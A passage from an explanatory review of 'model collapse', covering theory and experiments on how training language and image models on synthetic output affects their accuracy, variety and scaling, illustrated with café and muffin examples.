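Accumulating data therefore does not always prevent collapse. It is less clear whether the exceptions matter in practice, because Barzilai and Shamir built them to make a mathematical point. They argue that neural networks mostly satisfy the theorem's assumptions, at least approximately. For example, a language model gives every token a probability above zero, as the theorem requires. Large networks seem less likely to meet the requirement about informative data, because they have many redundant parameters that can change together without affecting the output.

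### Accumulation with new real data

On the web, old pages remain and people keep writing new ones. Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, analysed this combination. Each round adds new real data and new synthetic data to everything collected so far, with a constant real share r, and the learner cannot tell them apart. Suppose that, with n real examples and no contamination, the error would shrink in proportion to n^(−p). After t rounds of contaminated training, it is then at most proportional to

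t^(−min(p, r))

with an extra factor of log t when p and r are equal. The error therefore goes to zero for any real share above zero. The threshold is at r = p. Above it, the error falls at the same rate as with clean data, and below it, the real share sets the pace.

For an average, p is 1/2, so the threshold is 50% real data. With clean data, halving the error takes four times as many rounds. With 10% real data, the error is only guaranteed to shrink like t^(−0.1), and halving that bound takes 2^10, or 1,024, times as many rounds.

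An upper limit of this kind could be too pessimistic, but for averages it is not. Amin and colleagues derived the variance exactly. In units of the first round's variance, and with r as the real share, it follows the recursion

variance_t = ((t − r)/t)² × variance_(t−1) + 1/t²

The table applies this formula and the earlier ones to the muffins, again assuming the spread is known. The first batch is entirely real in every case.

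| What the café trains on | Variance after 10 rounds | After 100 | After 1,000 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement, no new real data | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | Grows without limit |
| Replacement, 10% new real data | 4.6 | 5.3 | 5.3 | Stays at 5.3 |
| Accumulation, no new real data | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 | Approaches 1.645 |
| Accumulation, 10% new real data | 1.12 | 0.78 | 0.50 | Falls to zero, very slowly |
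| Accumulation, real data only | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 | Falls to zero |

By round 1,000, the café with 10% new real data has weighed about 10,000 real muffins. The average of those muffins alone would have a variance of about 0.01, one-fiftieth of the café's 0.50. The café's estimate is less accurate because it cannot tell which muffins are real, and the generated ones keep adding its old errors back into the pool.

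When more than half the data is real, the error shrinks at the same rate as with clean data but remains larger. Amin and colleagues' recursion implies that the variance approaches 1/(2r − 1) times what clean data would give, where r is the share of real data. With 75% real data the factor is 2, so reaching the same accuracy takes twice as many rounds. If the real data could be identified and the rest discarded, it would take only a third more rounds than with clean data.

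Models that learn slowly even from clean data have a lower threshold. If p is 0.1, a real share of just over 10% preserves the rate, but such a model needs 1,024 times as much data to halve its error, even when all the data is clean.

Wang and colleagues' theorem assumes that the learning method has a guaranteed convergence rate for every distribution in a suitably broad class, including mixtures of real and generated data. It does not directly cover methods based on likelihood or cross-entropy, the loss used to train language models. In a small test, however, they fine-tuned a language model with 10% real text in every round, and it kept improving. The real data must also be representative. If it has a constant bias, the models converge to the biased distribution. If the bias in new data fades over time, the models can still reach the true distribution, but no faster than the bias fades.

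### A mistake that new data does not correct

Amin and colleagues found a case in which ordinary learning never recovers, even though real data keeps coming in and nobody deletes anything. This can happen when more than half of the new labels are synthetic. Their example is a simple classifier. The café's equivalent is a program that decides from a drink's name whether it goes in a hot cup or a cold one. The program trains on 1,000 orders labelled by the staff. There is a 37% chance that none of those orders is for an iced rooibos, in which case the program has to guess and might choose hot.

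In later rounds, staff label 10% of the orders and the program labels the other 90%. The program gives each drink the majority label from earlier orders. For the rooibos, wrong labels are nine times as common as right ones. If the first label after the guess is wrong, the right ones will probably never catch up. Overall, there is an 80% chance (2 × 0.9 − 1) that wrong labels always outnumber right ones from that first label onward.

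The average muffin weight recovered with the same 10% of real data because every real muffin moved it a little. The cup program, like a language model at a temperature of zero, gives only the most common answer, so a minority of correct labels has no effect on its output. If it answered "hot" and "cold" in proportion to the labels it had seen, it would eventually recover, though at the same slow rate of t^(−0.1). The example does not contradict Wang and colleagues' theorem, which assumes a learner that can represent a mixture of right and wrong labels. The cup program doesn't meet that assumption because it always gives the same answer for the same drink.

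The mistake hardly affects the average error, but everyone who orders an iced rooibos gets the wrong cup.

A program can avoid this problem by keeping a copy of its predecessor and comparing each new label with the predecessor's answer. Any label that disagrees must have come from a person. Amin and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm whose error falls to zero roughly as t^(−1/2), whatever the synthetic share, as long as some labels are real. The algorithm must be given that share, and the proof ignores how much computation the algorithm needs. The method would be hard to apply to web text because a language model can in principle produce any sentence, so no single sentence is proof that a person wrote it.

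### Models that learn from each other

All these results concern a single line of models training on its own output, but text on the web comes from many models. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent such a system as a network, with an arrow from each model to every model that trains on its output. The sources, which have no incoming arrows, are real data and any model trained once on real data and never updated. Every other model retrains in each round on new data from the sources and models that point to it.

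A model avoids collapse in this network if everything it learns from, directly or through other models, can be traced back to at least one stable source. It does not need to train on any real data itself. This fits with distillation, in which developers train a small "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher". The student can do well on purely synthetic data if the teacher's errors are under control.

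A stable source of real data doesn't prevent collapse if the rest of the data comes from a model that is collapsing. Suppose one branch of the café retrains only on its own generated muffins, and a second branch takes half its data from the first and half from real muffins. After 100 rounds, the variance of the first branch's error is about 100 square grams. The second branch averages the two halves, so its variance is a quarter of that, about 25. It is typically wrong by 5 grams even though half its data is real, and its error keeps growing for as long as the first branch's does.

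Wu and colleagues proved their condition for linear regression and, with large samples, for a broader class of standard estimators. Their setup discards data from earlier rounds, as the replacement regime does. The second branch would be safe if the first added even a small, steady share of real muffins to its training data.

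## Theory: how synthetic data changes the gains from scale

AI developers usually train each new model on more data than the last, and a scaling law describes how much better they can expect it to be. Researchers find these laws by training many models and fitting a curve to the results. For data, the usual curve is

test loss = constant + A × T^(−c)

where T is the amount of training data. The constant is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. If c is 1/2, four times as much data halves the rest of the loss. If c is 1/3, halving it takes eight times as much. Synthetic data can change any of these numbers, and the consequences differ a good deal.

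### Why rare items matter so much

Suppose the café has an endless menu, and the drink ranked i in popularity accounts for 0.608/i² of orders. The top drink gets 61%, the second 15%, the third 7% and the hundredth 0.006%. These shares follow a power law, as word frequencies roughly do. A very simple model learns the recipe for every drink on its T training receipts and fails on all the others. Its test error is the chance that the next customer orders a drink it has never seen, which is about 0.69/√T.

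Increasing the number of receipts from 100 to 10,000 cuts the error from 6.9% to 0.69%. None of this improvement comes from coffee, which the model had already learned. Most of it comes from drinks ranked between about 8th and 80th. The next hundredfold increase in data will help mainly with drinks ranked between about 80th and 800th, so most of the expected gain will be lost if the data doesn't include them.

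*A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) used this kind of model to work out how synthetic data changes scaling laws. The items on the menu can also stand for skills, some of which a model needs constantly and others once in a million questions.

### A floor set by the missing tail

Suppose a generator prints only the 100 most popular drinks, as top-k sampling with k = 100 would. The missing drinks make up 0.60% of real orders. A model that trains on the generator's receipts will fail on all of those orders, however many receipts it sees. Dohmatob and colleagues proved that, for a power law with exponent β (2 in the café) and a cut at rank k, the error is proportional to

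T^(−(β−1)/β) + k^(−(β−1))

up to constant factors. More data shrinks only the first term, so the gains stop once T exceeds roughly k^β, or 10,000 receipts in this example.

| Training receipts | Error, real data only | Error, synthetic data only | Error, 90% synthetic and 10% real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.9% | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| 1,000 | 2.2% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.69% | 0.79% | 0.78% |
| 100,000 | 0.22% | 0.60% | 0.50% |
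| 1,000,000 | 0.07% | 0.60% | 0.22% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.02% | 0.60% | 0.07% |

With up to 1,000 receipts, synthetic data is as good as real data, because a model trained on so few receipts would not have learned the drinks missing from the synthetic data anyway. A test at that scale would therefore not reveal the problem.

The last column shows a plateau followed by a recovery. Between 10,000 and 100,000 receipts the model gains little, because it has already learned the common drinks and has seen too few real receipts to learn the rare drinks. After that, the error falls at the normal rate, but the café needs ten times as many receipts as it would with real data alone. Dohmatob and colleagues proved that any constant share of real data, however small, eventually produces this recovery. Their proof applies only when each question has a single right answer, as a recipe or a sum does. When the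 model has to learn probabilities, as it does with ordinary text, the synthetic data keeps pulling its estimates away from the real probabilities, and the recovery is incomplete.

A generator trained on a finite sample has a cut-off even without a top-k setting. If it trained on 10,000 real receipts, it missed drinks that together make up 0.69% of orders, so a later model trained on its output cannot get its error below 0.69%, however much output it uses. Dohmatob and colleagues add the same penalty for each further generation, which would give 7.6% after ten more rounds of 10,000 receipts. That is too pessimistic here. The family-tree recursion for genetic drift gives about 1.7%, because the drinks most at risk disappear early and the remaining ones tend to have more copies.

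Low temperatures thin the tail without cutting it off. At a temperature of 0.8, the café's exponent rises from 2 to 2/0.8 = 2.5, and the error falls as T^(−0.4) instead of T^(−0.5). Reducing the error to a hundredth of its starting value then takes 100,000 times as much data instead of 10,000 times. (Dohmatob and colleagues state the condition with a smaller exponent, but their formula gives slower learning only when the exponent is larger.)

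A developer could also buy real data about the tail. In the theory, this restores the original scaling law only if the real data starts almost exactly where the synthetic data stops. Data from further out doesn't restore the law, and Dohmatob and colleagues call it worthless, but it can still reduce error. If the café bought receipts for every drink from rank 201 onwards, it would still miss the 0.30% of orders that are for drinks ranked 101 to 200, so the error floor would only halve.

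The group tested these ideas on a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, that learned to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The probability that two random whole numbers have greatest common divisor i is 0.608/i², the same formula as for the café's menu. The network learned new divisors in bursts. When it trained only on an earlier network's answers, its progress tapered off and it failed to learn some divisors that a network trained on real data had learned. Adding real examples to the training data produced the plateau and later recovery.

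### When the synthetic data is wrong

The generator's receipts were incomplete, but every recipe on them was correct. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Model Collapse*, studied synthetic data that contains a consistent error. They used linear regression, with one rule producing the real answers and a slightly different rule producing the synthetic ones. The learner pools all the examples, and the test uses only real data. In the simplest case, with n examples, d inputs, a synthetic share p and noise of variance σ², the error is about

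σ²d/n + p² × g²

Here g² is the average squared gap between the two rules' answers. The first term is ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as data is added. The second does not depend on n. With unlimited data, the model converges to a weighted average of the two rules, so its error is a fraction p of the gap, and squaring that gives p² × g².

Suppose real muffins weigh 100 grams on average and generated ones 110, both with a standard deviation of 10 grams. If 10% of the muffins are generated, the pooled average approaches 101 grams as more are weighed, so a larger sample with the same proportions will not remove the 1-gram error.

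| Synthetic share | Permanent error | Muffins needed before sampling error is equally small |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 gram | 100 |
| 1% | 0.1 grams | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 grams | 1,000,000 |

Dohmatob and colleagues write that a synthetic share of one in a thousand can be enough to stop larger training sets from helping. The preprint, *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), gives 1% instead. Both figures are illustrations, since the formula contains no threshold and any constant share above zero leaves some error that more data can't remove. But that error can be very small. At 0.1%, the remaining squared error is a millionth of what a model trained only on generated data would have. In a regression with 1,000 inputs and noise as large as the gap between real and synthetic data, sampling error would not fall to that level until the model had been trained on a billion examples.

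Making the model larger does not remove the floor. Dohmatob and colleagues found that synthetic data can do more damage to larger models, up to the interpolation threshold, where a model has roughly as many parameters as training examples and can fit them all exactly. Beyond this threshold, extra size may reduce the damage but does not eliminate it.

Li and Zou (2026), in *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, offer an explanation. A small model cannot represent all the differences between the real and synthetic rules, so it cannot learn all the synthetic rule's mistakes. In their version, the floor is proportional to

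p² × (1 − D^(1−b))

where D is the number of parameters and b, which is greater than 1, describes how quickly the mistakes fade in finer detail. With b = 2, going from 10 parameters to 100 raises the factor in brackets from 0.90 to 0.99, and it can never exceed 1. The larger model also fits the real pattern better, and that gain can outweigh the higher floor.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem holds the synthetic share, p, constant as the dataset grows. If a developer has a fixed stock of synthetic examples and keeps adding real ones, p tends to zero and the floor disappears. Schaeffer and colleagues think the real share of web data is falling, though they consider it unclear whether it will approach zero. In that respect, assuming a constant share may be optimistic.

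*Strong Model Collapse* also assumes that the gap between the two rules is fixed, so the generator never improves. In Wang and colleagues' accumulating loop, any constant share of real data eventually brought the error to zero, because each new model was trained on better data and then generated better data. Real generators fall between these two cases. Developers replace them with better ones, but several generations can share the same bias, such as a preference for typical phrasing. If a new generator halves the gap, the squared error at the floor falls by three-quarters.

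Giving less weight to synthetic data also helps, provided the developer can identify it. If the café counts each generated muffin as a tenth of a real one, a 10% share has the effect of a 1.1% share, and the permanent error falls from 1 gram to about 0.11 grams. Dohmatob and colleagues argue that such adjustments cannot generally prevent strong collapse unless they remove all but a vanishing share of the synthetic data. Some permanent error does remain, but a developer may be satisfied with a much smaller one.

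The order of training also matters. Li and Zou studied stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of adjusting a model slightly after each example or small batch. They confirmed that a floor proportional to p² appears when real and synthetic examples arrive in random order. The floor disappears, even with the same synthetic share, if the model trains on all the synthetic examples first and then on all the real ones.

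For example, suppose the café moves its estimate 1% of the way towards each new muffin's weight. If half the muffins are generated and they arrive in random order, the estimate hovers around 105 grams. If the generated muffins come first, the estimate reaches about 110 grams, then moves back towards 100 as the real ones arrive. After 500 real muffins, about 0.07 grams of the 10-gram bias remains. Random variation between muffins would still make the estimate jump around, so Li and Zou use steps that get smaller over time.

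In this arrangement, synthetic data only gives the model a starting point. It improves the result if it reduces errors that the available real data could not quickly correct. The method suits synthetic data that a developer makes on purpose. It is much harder to apply to web text, because the developer does not know which pages to put first.

### How much the critics' replies change

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that strong claims about collapse are misleading about real training, citing the proofs that test loss stays bounded when data accumulates. But a bounded loss can still have a floor. In the café example, the café that accumulated data without adding new real data gained nothing from its extra batches.

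Their objection is stronger when applied to magnitude. A theorem about unlimited data does not show that a developer will reach the floor with the data that exists. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) also describes a significant gap between collapse forecasts and practical progress with synthetic data, although its results depended on the kind of synthetic text. Yarin Gal, who co-wrote the *Nature* paper, told Communications of the ACM (2025) that collapse was an important consideration but not the imminent disaster described in some news coverage.

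Whether the floor matters for a particular model depends on the synthetic share, the size of the gap and the error the model would otherwise reach, none of which the theorem provides. A floor of 0.01 grams is irrelevant to a café that is still off by 2 grams, but it would matter to one trying to get within 0.001 grams.

### Getting worse and improving more slowly

People often take "collapse" to mean that later models are worse than earlier ones. This happens when new synthetic data replaces the earlier training data and, more slowly, in the fixed-budget training that Kazdan and colleagues studied.

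The scaling results mostly show slower improvement. Suppose one café trains only on real receipts, while another uses the mixture with 10% real data. Both start with 1,000 receipts and collect ten times as many for each new model. The first café's error falls from 2.2% to 0.69%, 0.22% and 0.07%, while the second's falls from 2.2% to 0.78%, 0.50% and 0.22%. The second café's models keep improving, but its fourth is only as good as the first café's third.

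This slower improvement is the form of collapse most relevant to the pace of AI progress. A developer that trains a worse model can keep using the old one and return to the old data, so the decline may never reach users. Neither step would recover gains that synthetic data prevented. The developer may not even notice the loss, because it has no clean version of the web to compare its results against. It would see only that additional data helped less than expected, which could also happen because the best text was already in the training set.

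## Laboratory experiments that train models on their own output

In a laboratory, researchers can keep clean data, which a developer working from the web does not have, and test every generation of models on the same real examples. In some of these experiments the models collapsed, and in others they remained stable. The outcome depended mostly on whether the researchers kept the real data in the training set.

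### The language experiment in *Nature*

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125M, a small Meta language model with 125 million parameters, on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about two million words. The model had already learned from a large body of general text, and fine-tuning continued its training on this smaller collection. Its perplexity on WikiText-2 articles fell from 115 to 34.

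To make the next training set, the researchers cut the original articles into blocks of 64 tokens, gave the model each block and had it write the next 64 tokens. The generated blocks formed a dataset as large as the original, and a model that made no errors would have reproduced the articles. They trained the next model on the generated blocks and repeated the process up to the ninth generation. They ran the experiment five times with different random seeds.

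The models generated text with a five-way beam search, which develops several continuations at once, keeps the five most probable after every token and outputs the most probable one at the end. If the café's model produced a single receipt this way, it would always be for coffee. The variety in the generated data therefore had to come from the prompts, which were real text in every generation.

In one version of the experiment, each model trained for five epochs (passes through the data), and the later training sets contained no original text. Shumailov and colleagues report that perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points, which would take the later models from 34 to between 54 and 62. The rise that Schaeffer and colleagues cite from the preprint is smaller. By either figure, the later models remained far better than OPT had been before fine-tuning. Measured by test loss, a model with a perplexity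 of 62 has lost about half of what it gained from fine-tuning on real text.

In the other version, every later training set included a random 10% of the original data, and performance fell only slightly. The scale on the graph for this version goes up to 42, compared with 60 for the version without real data. The real data probably explains most of the difference, but the experiment does not isolate its effect, because these models also trained for ten epochs instead of five.

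Even the version without real data kept some links to the original. OPT had already received general training, the prompts came from real articles, and each later generation started from the model that had scored best on real text. Shumailov and colleagues note that the collapse could have been more pronounced without this last choice.

One published example shows how the text changed. The prompt is a passage about the masons who built medieval parish churches in England. The model trained on real text continues with church architecture, although it dates the same church to both the 18th century and the late 19th. The next generation places a St. Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires. By the fifth generation, the continuation is a list of 24 languages. By the ninth, it is a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue and red tails that breaks off after the word "yellow".

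Language models often get stuck in lists like these even when trained only on human text. To test whether repetition was causing the decline, Shumailov and colleagues repeated the experiment with a penalty for reusing tokens. The models avoided repeats by choosing less suitable words, which the next models learned from. Perplexity doubled compared with the original, so repetition was not the only cause of the decline.

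However, the penalty also distorts the text, since normal English has to reuse words such as "the". Beam search pushes a model towards its most probable text, and the penalty pushes it away from words it has just used. In neither version did the models generate text in the proportions they had learned, as the proofs about chance assume. The experiment therefore shows that models degrade quickly when they are repeatedly trained on text generated this way, but not how much of the damage came from chance.

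### Measuring variety directly

Perplexity is a poor measure of whether a model's own writing has become more uniform. In *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (2023), Guo and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned language models on their predecessors' output for tasks such as summarising news and writing stories, and measured the variety of vocabulary, sentence structure and meaning. All three declined over the generations, most sharply in tasks that call for creativity, such as story writing.

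This is expected of a method that favours probable text. A news summary has only a few good versions, so a model that always picks the most likely one loses little, but a story can continue in thousands of ways, most of which are individually improbable.

It is hard to tell whether less varied text is also worse. In *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023), Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf avoided this problem by training a language model on logical expressions, which a program can check for correctness. Over successive rounds of training, the model kept producing correct expressions, but they became less varied. This decline depended on how much of the training data was synthetic, and adding fresh real data slowed it but did not stop it.

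This model would therefore have scored well throughout on a test of correctness alone. The result with fresh data also looks worse than the theory predicts, because in the theory a constant supply of real examples eventually stops the loss of variety. The two may be compatible, since the theory also predicts that variety will fall before levelling off below its original value, and an experiment may end before the levelling off becomes visible. Alternatively, the model's learning errors, which the simple theory leaves out, may keep adding to the loss.

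### Keeping the old data

Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared replacement and accumulation on the same models, so their results do not depend on differences between laboratories. They trained small GPT-2 and Llama 2 style language models, the largest with about 125 million parameters, from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories for young children. In every round, the latest model generated a dataset as large as the original. Test loss rose from round to round when the researchers replaced the earlier data with this dataset, but stayed level or fell when they added it to the earlier data.

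They found a similar contrast in two very different kinds of model. One was a diffusion model that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of drug-like molecules. The other was the face generator that stopped producing glasses, a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress each picture into a short list of numbers and rebuild the picture from it. The face generator's results were the least reassuring, because its error still rose when data accumulated, though much more slowly.

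The language experiment was a fairly weak test of whether models lose rare content from the tail of the distribution. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the TinyStories collection, so the experiment's "real" data was itself synthetic. The stories are designed to use words that a small child would know, so they contain few obscure facts or unusual dialects for a model to lose. If some had disappeared, test loss would not have changed much.

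Kazdan and colleagues added fixed-budget training, which keeps the sample size constant, to the comparison. They tested all three regimes on estimating a bell curve in several dimensions, fine-tuning a language model, and kernel density estimation, which builds a distribution by placing a small bump over every data point and adding the bumps up.

Models collapsed in all three tasks under replacement. Under accumulation, they remained stable even as the real share of the data fell towards zero. Under fixed-budget training, test loss rose slowly, with no sudden failure. The data pool is the same under a fixed budget as under accumulation, so stability evidently requires each model to train on enough of the real data, as well as keeping that data in the pool.

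*Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that developers can keep adding synthetic data with less fear of collapse as long as they keep the original human data. Kazdan and colleagues' results suggest a qualification. If a developer keeps every original page but can train on only a fixed number of pages each round, fewer of those pages will be originals with each round unless the developer deliberately selects them.

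### Image generators and the pull towards quality

Alemohammad and colleagues set up three training loops for image generators in the 2023 study whose levelling FID scores led to different verdicts. The fully synthetic loop is the same as replacement. In the synthetic augmentation loop, every model also trained on a fixed set of real images. The fresh data loop added new real images in each round. The models included StyleGAN2, trained on photographs of faces, and diffusion models trained on handwritten digits.

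Models degraded the most in the fully synthetic loop. Adding a fixed set of real images only slowed the decline, but adding enough new real images in every round prevented it. The team named the condition Model Autophagy Disorder, or MAD, after mad cow disease, which spread when farmers fed cattle the remains of other cattle.

The type of degradation depended on how the researchers sampled from the models. Image generators have a setting that favours typical, clean-looking pictures, which users usually prefer, over strange ones. In StyleGAN2, it moves the random numbers that determine each image closer to their average. In a diffusion model, it strengthens the guidance towards the requested kind of image. When the researchers didn't use such a setting, both precision (fidelity) and recall (coverage) fell over the generations. When they did, precision stayed about the same or improved, but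 recall fell faster.

Both can happen at once in the muffin example. Suppose the café always discards a few odd-looking generated weights, so that each round multiplies the variance by 0.9. After ten rounds, only 35% of the variance remains, and the standard deviation has dropped from 10 grams to 5.9. With batches of 100, chance alone took about 100 rounds to reduce the variance that much. Hardly any of the generated weights would look wrong, because almost all of them are close to 100 grams. Someone who inspected them one at a time would probably prefer the tenth model to the first. They would have to compare the generated weights with those of the real muffins to notice that the very small and very large ones were missing.

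A developer who picks the best-looking outputs for the next training set could make the same mistake. The face generators' output could remain attractive for several rounds while the faces became less varied.

Khelifa and colleagues ran a more recent experiment with diffusion models on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They trained for eight generations, with fresh real data making up from 10% to 90% of the training set. In every case the models approached the limit that the theory predicts and then stayed near it. They reached it faster when the share of fresh data was larger. With a small share, that limit lies further from the real photographs.

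The experiment also revealed a cause of damage that Khelifa and colleagues' main theorem leaves out. The generated photographs had less fine detail than real ones, and the shortfall grew fastest when there was little fresh data. The theorem is about the noise that remains when the program stops slightly early, which looks like grain in a photograph and so should add useless fine detail. The researchers attribute the loss of detail to the networks' own errors. Each network makes its images slightly too smooth, and the next network learns from them.

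Fresh data limits how far an error of this kind can build up. According to their formula, if every network made the same small error, the total would be at most 1/α times that error, where α is the share of fresh data. The limit is ten times the error with 10% fresh data and about 1.1 times with 90%. Their remedy for leftover noise, stopping the program later in each generation, would not correct the smoothing.

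### Facts, fluency and a change to the training loss

Errors of fact can be harder to notice than a loss of variety in faces. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments on "knowledge collapse", in which models continued to write grammatical, confident text after their factual accuracy had begun to fall. If this is typical, people who judge a model by how well it writes would be slow to notice the problem.

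Another experiment shows that the order is not always the same. In the preprint *FORTIFAI*, Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) described a method for delaying collapse. They worked with Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and Google's Gemma-3-1B, which have about a billion parameters each. A study in the journal *npj Artificial Intelligence* later presented the same method, as Parker (2026) reported in *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs*.

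They divided a real dataset into six equal parts, one for each stage of their loop, and trained the model on the first. At each later stage, the latest model rewrote the entire previous training set, and the researchers added the next part of the real data. The real share fell from 100% to 50%, 33%, 25%, 20% and finally about 17%, the same proportions as under accumulation, but none of the older pages kept their original form. By the last stage, the first part of the dataset had been rewritten five times.

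To test factual knowledge, they wrote five questions about every paragraph. Each question had a context with one true and one false continuation, and the model got it right if it assigned the true one a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%. They also used BLiMP, a test of grammar, and HellaSwag, which tests common sense by asking how an everyday scene is likely to continue.

Their method changes what the model learns from. Normally, every token in the training text contributes to the loss. Shabgahi and colleagues ignored any token to which the model already gave a probability above 0.9:

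loss for a token = −ln p if p ≤ 0.9, and 0 if p > 0.9

Truncated cross-entropy is a training loss that ignores very predictable tokens. The idea comes from a measurement on a fine-tuned Llama model, which assigned much higher probabilities to its own text than to text it had not seen. If very predictable tokens are a sign of synthetic text, ignoring them should reduce that text's influence, even though nobody has labelled it.

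The café can do something similar with the muffins whose variance shrinks by 10% each round. If it leaves out the tenth of the muffins closest to the average when it estimates the variance, the estimate is about 11% larger, which almost exactly cancels the shrinkage. If it left out a fifth, the variance would grow by about 12% per round and more than triple in ten rounds. Shabgahi and colleagues saw the same sensitivity in a simulated bell curve, where one threshold delayed the collapse considerably but a slightly lower one could make the spread grow without limit.

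The table gives Llama's scores on WikiText-2, the same collection that Shumailov and colleagues used.

| Test | Ordinary loss, stage 1 | Ordinary loss, stage 6 | Truncated loss, stage 1 | Truncated loss, stage 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar (BLiMP) | 75.1% | 63.3% | 76.8% | 63.6% |
| Common sense (HellaSwag) | 58.5% | 45.7% | 61.8% | 48.4% |
| Facts from the training text | 64.0% | 69.2% | 64.8% | 71.4% |

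With the ordinary loss function, the models' grammar got worse but their total score for facts improved, probably because the new articles at every stage gave later models more of the facts that the test covers. Despite the higher total score, accuracy fell on questions about the first part of the dataset, which the model kept rewriting. It dropped below 75% between the first and second generations of rewriting.

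The synthetic data may not have caused all of the decline in grammar and common sense. Each stage continued training the same model for ten epochs on a small set of Wikipedia text, which can make a model forget other things even if all the text is real. A comparison with a model trained for six stages on only real data would separate the two effects.

Truncated cross-entropy gave higher scores at the end, but mostly because the scores were already higher at the beginning. Grammar fell by 13.2 points with the new loss and by 11.8 with the ordinary one. Common sense fell by 13.4 and 12.8 points. On these two tests, then, the method did not slow the decline at all. It did better on a mixture of Wikipedia text, common-sense problems and school mathematics, where Llama finished 2.6 points ahead on average and Gemma 0.8 points. (The preprint's text gives 3.6 and 0.4, which do not match its own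 table.)

Shabgahi and colleagues measured how many generations Llama took to fall below 75% on questions about the first part of the dataset. They chose 75% because it is halfway between guessing and a perfect score. The model lasted a little over one generation with the ordinary loss and about three with the truncated one. The headline figure is that models could tolerate 2.3 times as much synthetic data, which Parker reports as a proportion 2.3 times as high. But both methods trained with the same proportions of synthetic data, so the experiment did not test how much more a model could tolerate. In their conclusion, they give the improvement as 1.7 times. With so few generations, the ratio depends heavily on where each method's line on the graph crosses 75%, so it is safest to conclude that Llama lasted one or two generations longer with the truncated loss.

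### Sorting the results by regime

These studies used different models and measures, but the results look much less contradictory when grouped by the data each generation saw.

| Regime | Study | Model and data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Shumailov and colleagues | OPT-125M, Wikipedia text | Perplexity rose clearly over nine generations |
| Replacement | Guo and colleagues | Language models, several writing tasks | Text became less varied |
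| Replacement | Gerstgrasser and colleagues | Small language models, children's stories | Test loss kept rising |
| Replacement | Kazdan and colleagues | Two statistical tasks and a language model | Collapse in all three |
| Replacement | Alemohammad and colleagues | Image generators, faces and digits | Quality or variety fell, depending on the sampling |
| 10% of the original data in each round | Shumailov and colleagues | OPT-125M, Wikipedia text | Minor loss |
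| Fixed real data plus synthetic data | Alemohammad and colleagues | Image generators, faces | Slower decline, then a plateau |
| Accumulation | Gerstgrasser and colleagues | Small language models, children's stories | Test loss level or lower |
| Accumulation | Kazdan and colleagues | Two statistical tasks and a language model | Stable test loss |
| Fixed-budget training | Kazdan and colleagues | Two statistical tasks and a language model | Test loss rose slowly |
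| Fresh data | Alemohammad and colleagues | Image generators | Stable if there was enough fresh data |
| Fresh data | Khelifa and colleagues | Diffusion models, small photographs | Settled at a distance from the real data |
| Fresh data, with all older data rewritten | Shabgahi and colleagues | Llama and Gemma, Wikipedia text | Grammar, common sense and older facts declined |

The best evidence that the regime matters comes from Gerstgrasser and colleagues and from Kazdan and colleagues, who kept the same kind of model and changed what happened to the old data. The models collapsed under some regimes and stayed stable under others. Model type mattered much less, and replacing the old data damaged language models, face generators and simple bell curves alike.

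The rewriting experiment supports the same conclusion. Its share of real data was the same as under accumulation, but its models still got worse on the oldest material. Real text about new subjects did little to protect what the models had learned from the first part, because every copy of that part was now synthetic. For rare facts, the overall percentage of real data probably matters less than whether someone keeps the particular pages that contain them.

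The regime does not explain all of the results. Within the same loop, whether image generators lost quality or mainly variety depended on how their output was sampled. The apparent damage also depends on what is measured. Accumulation kept the face generator's error fairly low, but glasses still disappeared from the faces. Briesch and colleagues' logical expressions stayed correct but became more alike.

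### How these loops differ from commercial training

The language models in these experiments have at most a few billion parameters, and the datasets are tiny by commercial standards. Meta's Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about seven million times the size of WikiText-2. With that much data, random sampling error should do far less damage. But if beam search caused most of the decline in the *Nature* experiment, large models trained on their predecessors' beam-search output could decline too.

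Most of the language experiments also fine-tune a model that has already learned English from human text. Shumailov and colleagues say they could easily have repeated theirs with larger models and full training, but chose not to because of the energy required. Fine-tuning may hide damage, because the model keeps some of its original knowledge. It may also add damage by making the model forget some of what it learned earlier. Gerstgrasser and colleagues avoided both problems by training from scratch, though only on children's stories.

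In nearly all of these experiments, a single line of models trains on its own output. Shabgahi and colleagues acknowledge that the web contains text from many models, built in different ways. Different mistakes may partly cancel out when a new model trains on text from all of them, but mixing the text will not correct a tendency the models share. The laboratory setup is closest to a company training on text from its own earlier models, which Yarin Gal advised companies to avoid when he spoke to Communications of the ACM.

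None of the main experiments above removed bad text between rounds. An ordinary filter for repeated phrases would probably have removed the repetitive text about jackrabbits before the next model trained on it. People also filter, since they rarely publish a chatbot's first answer if it is obviously wrong. But this kind of filtering does not remove fluent text with a wrong date, and it may rank such text above an awkward sentence by a human expert.

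A single round of contamination may also have no visible effect. Myakala and colleagues fine-tuned models on contaminated text and found no loss of accuracy that they could attribute to the contamination. They caution that their tests were small and that most of their synthetic text came from only one generation of models, so the result is limited evidence about repeated rounds of training.

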